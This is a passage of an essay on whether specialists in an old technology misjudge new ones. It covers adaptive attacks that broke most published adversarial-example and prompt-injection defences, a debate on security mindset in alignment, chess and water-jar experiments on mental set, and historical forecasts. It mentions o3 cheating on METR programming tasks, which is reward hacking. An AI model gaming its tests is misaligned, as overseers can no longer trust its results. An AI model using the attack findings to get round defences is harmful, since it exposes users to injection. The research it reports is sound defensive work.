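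Machine learning researchers had to learn several times that a defence needs adaptive testing, meaning testing against attacks designed to defeat it. In the 2010s they published many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past seven. Adaptive testing then became the accepted standard, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried to test them that way.

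When attention moved to language models, many researchers went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Under adaptive testing, the attack success rate was above 90% for most of them. For two, it rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95%. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that more than half of adaptive attacks succeeded against each of eight defences.

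| Study | Kind of defence | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Adversarial examples | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Adversarial examples | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Prompt injection | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 12 | 12 |

The studies used different standards for failure, and the researchers chose which defences to attack, so the table does not give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that published tests did not reliably predict whether a defence would withstand attack.

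Nasr and colleagues trace a mistaken assumption about attacking language models to machine learning researchers' own earlier work on image classifiers. In conventional security, the best attacks come from human ingenuity, with software as an aid. With image classifiers, a simple algorithm could break a defence far more effectively than a person could, and researchers then approached language models the same way. But the automated attacks were slow and expensive, and skilled people kept beating them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks never did. Someone who knew only conventional security would have had a better idea of what to expect than the machine learning researchers did.

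That advantage may not last, because language models are now automating adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated". For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built an attacker from a language model that revised its approach after each failure, and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much fixed tests overstate a defence's strength. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026), which introduces a shared platform for such tests, found that defences that did well on one benchmark often did badly on others.

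The best models have improved, but none is immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts, and 66% at the largest budget. It was also the strongest attacker in the study.

The people who exposed the weak defences used their expertise in machine learning to apply a principle from computer security. Nicholas Carlini, who took part in three of the four studies in the table, specializes in attacking machine learning systems, and all four studies required a detailed understanding of how models work.

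### Which principles carry over

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. It carries over well to machine learning because it does not depend on how the part works inside. David C recommends a simple version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads text from someone gets no more privileges than that person has. An assistant that reads email from strangers should therefore be able to do only what a stranger may do. This is safe but makes the assistant much less useful, since people mostly want it to read their email and then act on it.

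Security designers also assume that an attacker will eventually get in, so they plan to detect the intrusion and limit the damage. This approach applies at least as strongly to models as to ordinary software. Attackers usually need several tries, so a record of failed actions can give early warning. David C says that if the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The only defence that never failed in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* was also of this kind. Ordinary application code checked the model's answers before the user saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test suited that defence because the developers knew what the secrets were, so they could write a program to search for them. It is harder to write a program that recognizes actions that are harmful only in some circumstances.

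Patching carries over badly from conventional software to machine learning. A developer can train a model to resist one attack, but an attacker can rephrase it in unlimited ways. Training on a large set of attacks helps more, but it can still fail if an attacker finds a strategy missing from the set. Filtering the input for suspicious phrases has the same weakness, and David C warns against relying on it. Web security specialists should find this familiar, because lists of forbidden phrases were a poor defence against SQL injection too. They could replace the lists with parameterised queries, but developers of language models have no equally good alternative.

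Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, has recently become much more practical for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and a computer checked the proofs. Such work used to take experts years. A typical proof shows that a test program built from one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

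The proofs, which a language model wrote, do not extend to language models themselves. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, such as "the program does not crash", and nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a model to ignore a stranger's instructions while still using the stranger's email. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues hoped that researchers would extend existing methods for verifying neural networks to the large models that industry uses. For now, proofs are more likely to help with the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that enforces its privileges.

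### The security mindset and AI alignment

Some researchers think security expertise also applies to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky, whose early theories of AI risk may have carried over assumptions of their own, made the case in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

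10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

The program would not fail before the end of the universe even if it received a billion random inputs a second. But someone who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon by looking for one. Yudkowsky argues that the search matters more than the searcher's malice. Any process that selects strongly for unusual results, such as a powerful AI pursuing a goal, can find failures that would never happen by accident.

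Yudkowsky also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, from a deeper skill of removing assumptions. An ordinary paranoid hides the file of users' passwords, while a better designer stores only a scrambled version that the computer can check but cannot unscramble, so that the system no longer depends on keeping the file hidden. He concludes that AI designers should make a system stop after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for a person's approval, so that its safety does not depend on a guess about how fast it might improve. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), he argues that nobody can add security to a finished system, and that a novel project needs a founder who has this deeper skill, because an adviser would have too little authority.

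Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, objected in 2023 that most fields are unlike computer security, and machine learning especially so. A large network usually still works after engineers swap neighbouring layers or double its size, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption scheme would ruin it. Pope concluded that people should distrust intuitions imported from any older field, including security.

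Pope's main argument was that alignment research has no adversary. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt, but a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a solution, because the training process does not change to defeat it. Even attackers who don't adapt can succeed through persistence. If a defence stops each of 500 independent attempts with 99% probability, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Pope accepted that users attack finished models, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he thought the aim should be to avoid creating such an AI, which he did not consider an adversarial problem.

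Critics replied that the intelligence in question is inside the system. Training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may exploit any gap between the score and what people wanted. Pope answered that the laws governing training are not an adversary. One critic agreed but said that developers still need to think like security specialists when they choose what to reward, because most choices would produce an AI with the wrong goals. The critic also doubted that methods that work on a model that isn't reasoning about them would keep working on one that is. In a brief first reply, Yudkowsky said the essay was long, asked for its strongest point, and complained that it answered a podcast instead of his more careful writing.

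Later evidence supports each side on a different point. o3 cheated on METR's programming tasks without any outside attacker, probably because of how its training rewarded high scores, much as Yudkowsky's argument about search would predict. But when Anthropic's researchers improved models by training them to give ethical advice, nothing in the training process adapted to undo the improvement. Pope's argument is therefore more persuasive about how training responds to a fix than about whether the original reward was safe.

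Another of Pope's objections matters more for deciding how far to trust security experts. In computer security, people prove their skill by breaking things, and everyone can see whether a break is real. The failed defences in the table are evidence of this kind. In alignment, researchers often disagree about whether a result shows that a method is broken, let alone what it implies for more capable systems. Security experts can therefore draw on a long, checkable record when they say that a defence against prompt injection will fail, but they have no comparable record on whether a future AI will share human values.

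## Laboratory experiments on experts facing changed problems

Psychologists can give experts and other people the same altered problem and compare their answers. This is similar, on a small scale, to rerunning the spring of 1943 with an outsider in Alwyn Crow's place.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of puzzles about measuring water. In one, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe in *Scientific American*, three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice:

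127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's participants solved five introductory problems by the method B − A − 2C, where A, B and C are the jars. They then faced two "critical" problems, which could be solved by this method or a shorter one, and an "extinction" problem, which could be solved only by the shorter one.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
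| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

*Inflexibility of Experts* reviews the original demonstration of mental set before reporting its own experiments. In that demonstration, more than 80% of the participants kept using the long method on the critical problems that followed the introductory ones. On the extinction problem, which takes a single subtraction, 64% found no solution, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the introductory problems.

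The people with more experience did worse, as the strong version of the claim predicts, and practice is the only obvious difference between the groups. But solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 introductory problems. Flexibility fell roughly linearly with practice, although Luchins had informally reported that extra practice made no difference. If that trend continued indefinitely, someone with thirty years in a trade would be almost unable to change methods.

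### Chess players and the familiar checkmate

Chess is good for studying experts because ratings measure players' skill precisely. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation of 200 points. For *Inflexibility of Experts*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet recruited 34 players rated at least three standard deviations above average and showed them a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence in which White gives up the queen to trap the black king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

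The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. They all noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win. A separate group of 24 weaker players tried only this second version.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
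|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | — | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | — | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | — | 0% |

Masters given the first version did about as well as Class B players given the second, and the same gap appears at the other levels. The familiar solution therefore lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a difference so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game against the stronger one.

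This result doesn't support the stronger claim that knowing the smothered mate made masters worse than amateurs, because the comparison that suggests it is between two different problems. When the researchers showed the first version to some players weaker than candidate masters, all of them failed too. The experts performed far below their own ability, but never worse than less skilled people facing the same position.

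The six grandmasters all found the short win. A second experiment, with different players and four ordinary middle-game problems, found the same trend. International masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The researchers concluded, "The way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." This is good advice for chess players, because a grandmaster's extra knowledge is about the same game, but an expert in an old technology can keep learning about it for decades without learning anything about the new one.

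Their third experiment is closer to the question of old and new technology, though people rarely cite it. Twelve specialists in one chess opening looked at three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as these specialists know. In the third, the bishop is still on the bad square, but a knight has also moved, so the plan works again. All twelve solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and none of the other seven players did. Most of them thought of the right plan and rejected it.

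These players had learned a true rule about when something cannot work, and they applied it after the reason for it had gone. British rocket specialists made a similar mistake in 1944, when they told Jones that a rocket weighing only 12 tons was impossible. However, every player in the experiment knew the rule, so the results cannot show whether not knowing it would have helped.

The study also provides some evidence of overconfidence. Twelve other experts saw both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They expected 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to succeed, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. This is relevant to the weak version of the claim, but nobody asked people who don't play chess, and they might have guessed just as high.

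### What the players were looking at

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded players' eye movements to find out why they missed the shorter win. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had already found. A comparison group, which saw only the version without the smothered mate, looked evenly around the board at first and settled on the right squares shortly before announcing the answer.

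The distraction persisted even after the familiar solution was no longer available. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), the same researchers report that players who started with the second version solved it in 37 seconds. Equally strong players who had already struggled with the first version took 78 seconds, even though they had studied the position for longer.

If this happens outside chess, an expert's sincere claim to have considered the alternatives is weak evidence that they have. An outsider might notice something useful just by looking elsewhere.

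Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking in Canada with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players, in both groups, kept looking at the corner of the board involved in that move, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away. In the other three problems the familiar move was a blunder. Some club players chose it, but no expert did.

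The experts were as likely as novices to settle for a familiar answer when it was adequate, but they were better at rejecting it when it was bad. An expert in an old technology may therefore be more likely to miss a new method's advantages than to recommend an old method that no longer works.

### Bridge, tax law and baseball

The chess experiments kept the rules the same, but Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer. Changes that affected only how the game looked troubled the novices more, while changes to its deeper structure, such as the bidding procedure, troubled the experts more.

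In the study of bridge players under altered rules, experts still outperformed novices. Their performance fell more than the novices' did, partly because they started from a higher level. People often cite this study first when they argue that expertise makes people rigid.

*Inflexibility of Experts* objects that bridge with new rules is a different game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. The objection is fair if the question is whether skill makes people rigid within their own field. But that same change makes the bridge study useful for understanding judgments about successor technologies, since rocket specialists who knew only cordite were also judging something outside their expertise.

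A study of accountants gives more support to the strong version. Garry Marchant and colleagues (1991) asked people to apply a newly written tax provision that disallowed certain standard business deductions, a task that resembles accountants' actual work. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports that the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the provision correctly, even though both groups had just read it.

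Jennifer Wiley ran three experiments using word puzzles in which the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each of them. Given *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, for example, a baseball fan may think of *home*, because home plate is where the batter stands. *Home* also goes with *broken* but not with *shot*, and the answer is *glass*. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on such misleading puzzles than people who knew little, and their search stuck more closely to baseball the more they knew about it.

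Wiley's result supports the strong version, but only on items designed to mislead baseball fans. The fans would have had an advantage on puzzles whose answers came from baseball. The experiment shows that knowledge can do harm when it suggests the wrong answer, but not how often this happens. A new technology presents both kinds of problem, in proportions that no experimenter has set.

Another well-known result has not held up. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt (1995) asked people to judge the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. The surface stays level however the container tilts, but waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. Hecht and Proffitt proposed that the servers had learned to think about the liquid relative to the glass, which helps them avoid spills. Two years later, Ross Vasta and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled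 version and found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

### Dane's cognitive entrenchment

Practice made people less flexible with water jars, but greater skill made chess players more flexible, so the amount of experience alone can't explain both results. One plausible reason for the difference is that Luchins's participants practised a single method, whereas chess players meet thousands of different positions and learn which details matter in each.

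Dane's theory of cognitive entrenchment offers a more general explanation. Experts whose work keeps changing have to keep revising their schemas, so someone who has made the same product by the same process for twenty years should be more entrenched than an equally skilled person who has worked with many products and processes.

The theory fits the contrast between the water-jar and chess experiments, though Dane proposed it without running an experiment. It fits the accountants less well. Tax law changes constantly, so accountants should be used to revising what they know, but they still made mistakes with the new provision. Perhaps most changes to tax law alter amounts and thresholds but not standard deductions, so the accountants had practised only one kind of revision.

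The usual definition treats expertise as close adaptation to a stable task, which almost guarantees trouble when the task changes. Some researchers who study experts at work would also count the ability to keep adapting as the job changes. This describes many good professionals better, but it can prevent researchers from testing whether expertise in an older technology misleads judgments about a new one, because an engineer who misjudges the new technology may no longer count as an expert.

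### Film cameras and digital cameras

The experiments closest to the claim come from marketing research. Moreau, Lehmann and Markman (2001), in *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products*, ran two experiments on how people who know an existing product well respond to a new one. They reasoned that people understand a new product by analogy, transferring knowledge from a familiar one, so the result should depend on how well the two match.

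The researchers distinguished continuous innovations, which improve on an existing product, from discontinuous ones, which work differently. For people who own film cameras, a better film camera is a continuous innovation and a digital camera is a discontinuous one. Experts said they understood continuous innovations better than novices did, saw more net benefits (advantages minus drawbacks) in them, and so liked them more.

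For discontinuous innovations, the result reversed. Experts in film cameras reported understanding a digital camera less well than novices did, saw fewer net benefits in it, and liked it less. But experts who also had relevant knowledge from a second field could understand and appreciate the new product.

Much of a film photographer's knowledge is about lenses, light and exposure, and it still applies to digital cameras because they also focus light on a surface. But the photographer has also learned that each picture costs money, that nobody can see it until the film is developed, and that a roll holds at most 36. A digital camera removes all three limits. Someone who thinks of it as a kind of film camera may see an expensive device with poor resolution, and may not think of taking two hundred pictures and deleting most of them. A person who also knows computers is better prepared to understand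 a digital camera, because they are used to copying and deleting files for free.

This finding about a second field may be the most useful result in the experimental literature. It suggests that the older knowledge does harm mainly when a person has no other knowledge to draw on. The historical cases fit this, although they are not controlled comparisons. Jelinek and Bahl came to speech recognition from information theory, and Carlini attacks machine learning defences with a thorough knowledge of how the models work. In both cases, a second body of knowledge helped people see what specialists in one field had missed.

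People who have two kinds of knowledge don't necessarily use both. *What Is It?* (Moreau, Markman and Lehmann, 2001) reports two further experiments on really new products that resemble more than one familiar category. People tended to base their expectations on the first plausible category they heard. Leahy's complaint about the word "bomb" concerned this same tendency.

The camera experiments favour the strong version of the claim, but with important qualifications. Liking a product less is not an error. Around 2000, digital cameras cost much more than film cameras of similar quality and recorded less detail, so an expert who saw few benefits in buying one may have judged the purchase better than an enthusiastic novice. The experts' lower comprehension is stronger evidence, but experts may report understanding less because they realize how much there is to understand. In that case the novices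 were overconfident, which is the reverse of the weak version.

The participants were also consumers, not camera engineers. Because the experimenters could not randomly assign expertise in film photography, the experts may have differed from novices in age or in how much they had already spent on film equipment. The experimenters did not ask participants whether digital cameras would replace film, and a person who sees no reason to want a product can still correctly predict that others will buy it.

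Some experts may do badly because they don't pay attention. In three other consumer studies, people with more prior knowledge learned less about a new product than people with less, even though they were capable of learning more, because they paid too little attention when reading about it. Age and past spending can't explain this result, since it also occurred when the experimenters created the difference in knowledge themselves. This kind of failure should be easier to correct than entrenchment, since an expert with a reason to read carefully should outperform everyone else.

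Goehring, Mezzanotti and Ravid (2024, revised April 2026) suggest another explanation, based on records of American film directors' switch from film to digital cameras. Directors early in their careers led the change, as we would expect from entrenchment, but the researchers found that career concerns explained the pattern better than the alternatives they examined. Technical skill also played a part. An established director may understand a digital camera well and still prefer not to risk a reputation on it, which from outside looks the same as failing to understand it.

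### People who feel like experts

The weak version of the claim depends on confidence, which most of these experiments did not measure. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning measured something close to it in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks".

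People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology claimed to recognize invented biological terms. Warning participants that some of the terms were fake did not weaken the relationship. In the last study, the researchers made some people feel knowledgeable about geography, and those people were more likely to say they knew of places that do not exist. That study is the best evidence that feeling expert causes these false claims, because it changed how expert people felt without teaching them anything.

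The 2015 studies linked false claims of knowledge to people's opinion of their own knowledge, which can be high without expertise. The British Psychological Society nevertheless took the research to mean that experts are particularly vulnerable to claiming too much. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, distinguished self-rated expertise from real expertise. People who considered themselves experts claimed more false knowledge, while people with real expertise claimed less. Real expertise protected people more when they rated themselves highly.

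This weakens the case for the weak version when the speaker is a true expert addressing a question within their field. It is less reassuring about someone like Leahy, who felt like an expert on the bomb but whose expertise was in something else. The 2024 study tested people on the subject they knew, so it doesn't show whether knowledge of one technology protects against false confidence about the next.

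### From puzzles to forecasts

Many participants in these experiments were students or ordinary consumers. Chess masters and accountants are experts, but a chess player can see the whole board, whereas Crow's committee had to estimate a rocket's weight from a photograph without most of the relevant facts, which were in Germany. Expert reviewers of grant proposals face a more realistic test because they have to judge work that nobody has done yet.

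Time could reduce the effects or increase them. Someone who misses a checkmate in ten seconds might find it the next day, and a specialist with a year to study a new technology can read about it, talk to the people building it and try it out. But the specialist might also spend that year defending a first opinion in public. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out which matters more.

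The experiments also mostly tested people one at a time. Chess players working alone on a laptop had no colleagues to suggest an alternative, as Lubbock did when his sketch changed the minds of most of the British rocket committee. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how long a mental set lasts among colleagues who disagree, though they may understate how long it lasts among colleagues who all trained in the same technology.

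Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000) asked experienced bushfire fighters to predict how a fire would spread. The experts gave opposite answers to the same problem when it was presented in different contexts. They evidently had the knowledge to make either prediction, and the context determined which part of it they used. Only the most senior expert in the study resolved the contradiction, but one person is weak evidence about the effect of seniority. The other firefighters' answers suggest an easy way to check any expert's forecast, by asking the same question twice, once in the terms of the old technology and once in the terms of the new one.

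## How often established specialists are wrong: records of science and industry

The laboratory experiments show that familiar knowledge can mislead an expert, but not how often this happens at work. Lists of famously wrong predictions cannot show this either, because they leave out the predictions that were right.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), both used famous failed predictions by Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright to argue that nobody should rely on experts who call a technology impossible or distant. Michael Aird largely agreed with their conclusion but argued in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) that the three cases support it less clearly than they seem to.

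### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

In 1933 Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, called the idea of getting useful energy from it "moonshine". Ord writes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. But he adds in a footnote that the remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way, and that historians dispute the exact date. Aird finds the error less surprising if the prediction helped cause its own failure. A reader objected that this makes matters worse, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect.

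Rutherford was also right about the method he had studied, bombarding atoms with accelerated particles, which takes more energy than it yields. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg discusses the same kind of mistake in a 1940 *Scientific American* article. French physicists had started a chain reaction in uranium under water and watched it die out. They warned that the result might hold only for their own experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Engineers then changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons or using a form of uranium that fast neutrons can split.

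In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when someone asked what "remote" meant, he said ten percent. In December 1942 he was running the first reactor. His forecast scores very badly on the Brier scale, (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. But someone who gives 10% to ten events, one of which happens, averages 0.09, far better than someone who always says 50%. Nobody can tell from a single case whether Fermi was a bad forecaster or a good one who gave 10% to an event that happened.

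One of Aird's critics replied that a listener who hears "remote" is misled whatever number the speaker has in mind, which is a good reason to ask experts for numbers. The critic also thought the number was a distraction, because Fermi still believed a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. I think both points are fair, but they show that forecasting was hard, not that Fermi did it badly.

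The evidence for Wilbur Wright's prediction is a 1908 speech in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright may have embellished the story, or he may have made the prediction because he was frustrated that day.

Rutherford, Fermi and Wright were all successor experts, people with working experience of the new technology rather than the older one. Rutherford and Fermi were the leading experts in the new field, and Wright was inventing the aeroplane. Their mistakes suggest at most that people who know a new technology can still underestimate it.

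### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

Aird's more important objection would apply even if every story were true. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose history contains 10,000 recorded expert predictions about technology. A writer looking for four failures could find them whether experts were right 99% of the time, which would leave 100 failures, or 1% of the time, which would leave 9,900.

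| Evidence | Probability if experts are right 99% of the time | Probability if experts are right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A writer looking for four failures finds them | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Four predictions drawn at random all fail | 0.000001% | 96% |

The first row has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often experts are wrong. The second row has a ratio of nearly 100 million.

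One reader argued that even chosen examples can set a minimum, though only a minimum. If there are only about a hundred technologies as important as nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, and those two took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so. This is correct, but it counts surprises to the world at large rather than errors by specialists. Another reader complained that anyone with enough ingenuity can find a reason why a failed prediction was not a serious one. Successful predictions can be dismissed in the same way, so a researcher who wants an error rate has to decide which predictions count before looking at the outcomes.

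### The Western Union memo

One popular example fits the claim perfectly but is not genuine. In the story, set in 1876, a committee at the telegraph company Western Union advises against buying Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent. In the supposed memo, the committee calls the idea "idiotic on the face of it" and complains that Bell's group are outsiders who do not understand the true problems.

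Somebody made the memo up. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by Phil Lapsley, reports that it seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal. Chauncey Depew, usually described as the company president who received the memo from the committee, was a railway lawyer who joined the board in 1881 and never ran the company.

Western Union's president, William Orton, probably did turn down an offer from Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) reports that the refusal earned Orton a reputation for making the worst decision in American business history. The only source for the famous price of $100,000 is a 1915 recollection by Bell's assistant.

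Orton knew about the telephone. He had invited Bell to demonstrate his work at Western Union's headquarters in 1875, and the company later acquired rival patents and had Thomas Edison design a telephone for it. He also disliked Hubbard, who had lobbied Congress to set up a competing telegraph service. When Depew asked whether to invest $10,000 in Bell's invention, Orton called it a toy and added that if it had any value, Western Union would take it away from Bell. He went to Depew's house that evening to repeat this, which suggests he did not believe the invention was worthless.

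Orton also had honest reasons for doubt. Most of his business was short commercial messages, and a telegraph wire could carry four of them at once, while the telephone had a short range and needed a line to itself. In an article for the telephone's centenary, Wolff (1976), in *Innovation*, judged that what happened "wasn't so ridiculous after all". Orton's advice to Depew is poor evidence of a telegraph expert's sincere opinion, because vested interest explains it at least as well.

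### Doubts that proved right

Specialists who correctly say that something will not work are rarely celebrated for it. In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Nuclear physicists objected that the fusion they claimed would have released enough radiation to kill them.

Their reasoning was simple. When two nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse, they release on average about 3.7 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and about half of the reactions give off a neutron. One watt of heat is one joule a second, so it would require

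1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second

and would produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second. The jar was supposed to be producing several watts, and nobody in the room was ill.

Defenders of cold fusion answered that the physicists knew only hot fusion, and that nuclei packed into a piece of palladium might behave differently. The objection was reasonable, since rules learned from an older technology may not apply to a new one, but it needed evidence, and none was found. A team funded by Google looked again and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

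Theranos claimed to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Specialists in laboratory medicine knew that, whatever the machine, blood squeezed from a finger mixes with tissue fluid, and a very small sample may contain too little of a rare substance to measure. The company closed in 2018 after journalists and regulators found that its own device was unreliable and that it ran most tests on ordinary equipment.

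I have picked these two cases because the doubters were right, so they give no error rate either.

### Older scientists and new theories

The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that knows it. If he was right, the scientists who had worked longest with an old theory should be the last to accept its replacement.

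David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested in *Planck's Principle* whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas. They studied British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among the majority who had accepted it by 1869, older scientists had done so as quickly as younger ones. Across the whole group, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

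Peter Messeri (1988) studied 96 North American earth scientists who lived through the arrival of plate tectonics. Before 1966, when most of the profession still believed that continents did not move, the few who adopted the new view had been working longer than the rest. Those who had changed their minds by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers. Younger scientists took the lead only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory is risky, and that senior scientists can take that risk more safely. He also points out that Planck's own early work won acceptance in little more than ten years, partly thanks to Ludwig Boltzmann, who was fourteen years older than Planck.

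These results count against the strong version of the claim, since long experience with the old theory did not stop people from judging the new one well. But both studies cover only theories that turned out to be true, so they leave out the cases where older scientists correctly rejected false ones.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited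 papers.

The study did not record what any star thought of any new idea, so it supports Planck less strongly than it seems to. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous expert in the expert's own field, which could happen even if the expert's judgment were perfect. The study does show that a field can miss good ideas from outside while a dominant expert is alive, which is a reason to look for outside opinions even when the expert has made no mistake.

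Other tests of Planck's remark have produced differing results. The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* reports that Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found early-career biomedical scientists more likely to try newer ideas. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, describe the overall evidence as mixed. They think one reason is that some researchers count people entering a field, others count people leaving, and few separate both from people changing their minds. When they separated these effects in more than 23,000 novels, the turnover of authors explained more of the change in topics than authors' own changes did. But a novelist who keeps writing about the same topics is not making an error, and a chemist who keeps using an old technique may not be either.

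### Expert reviewers and unfamiliar proposals

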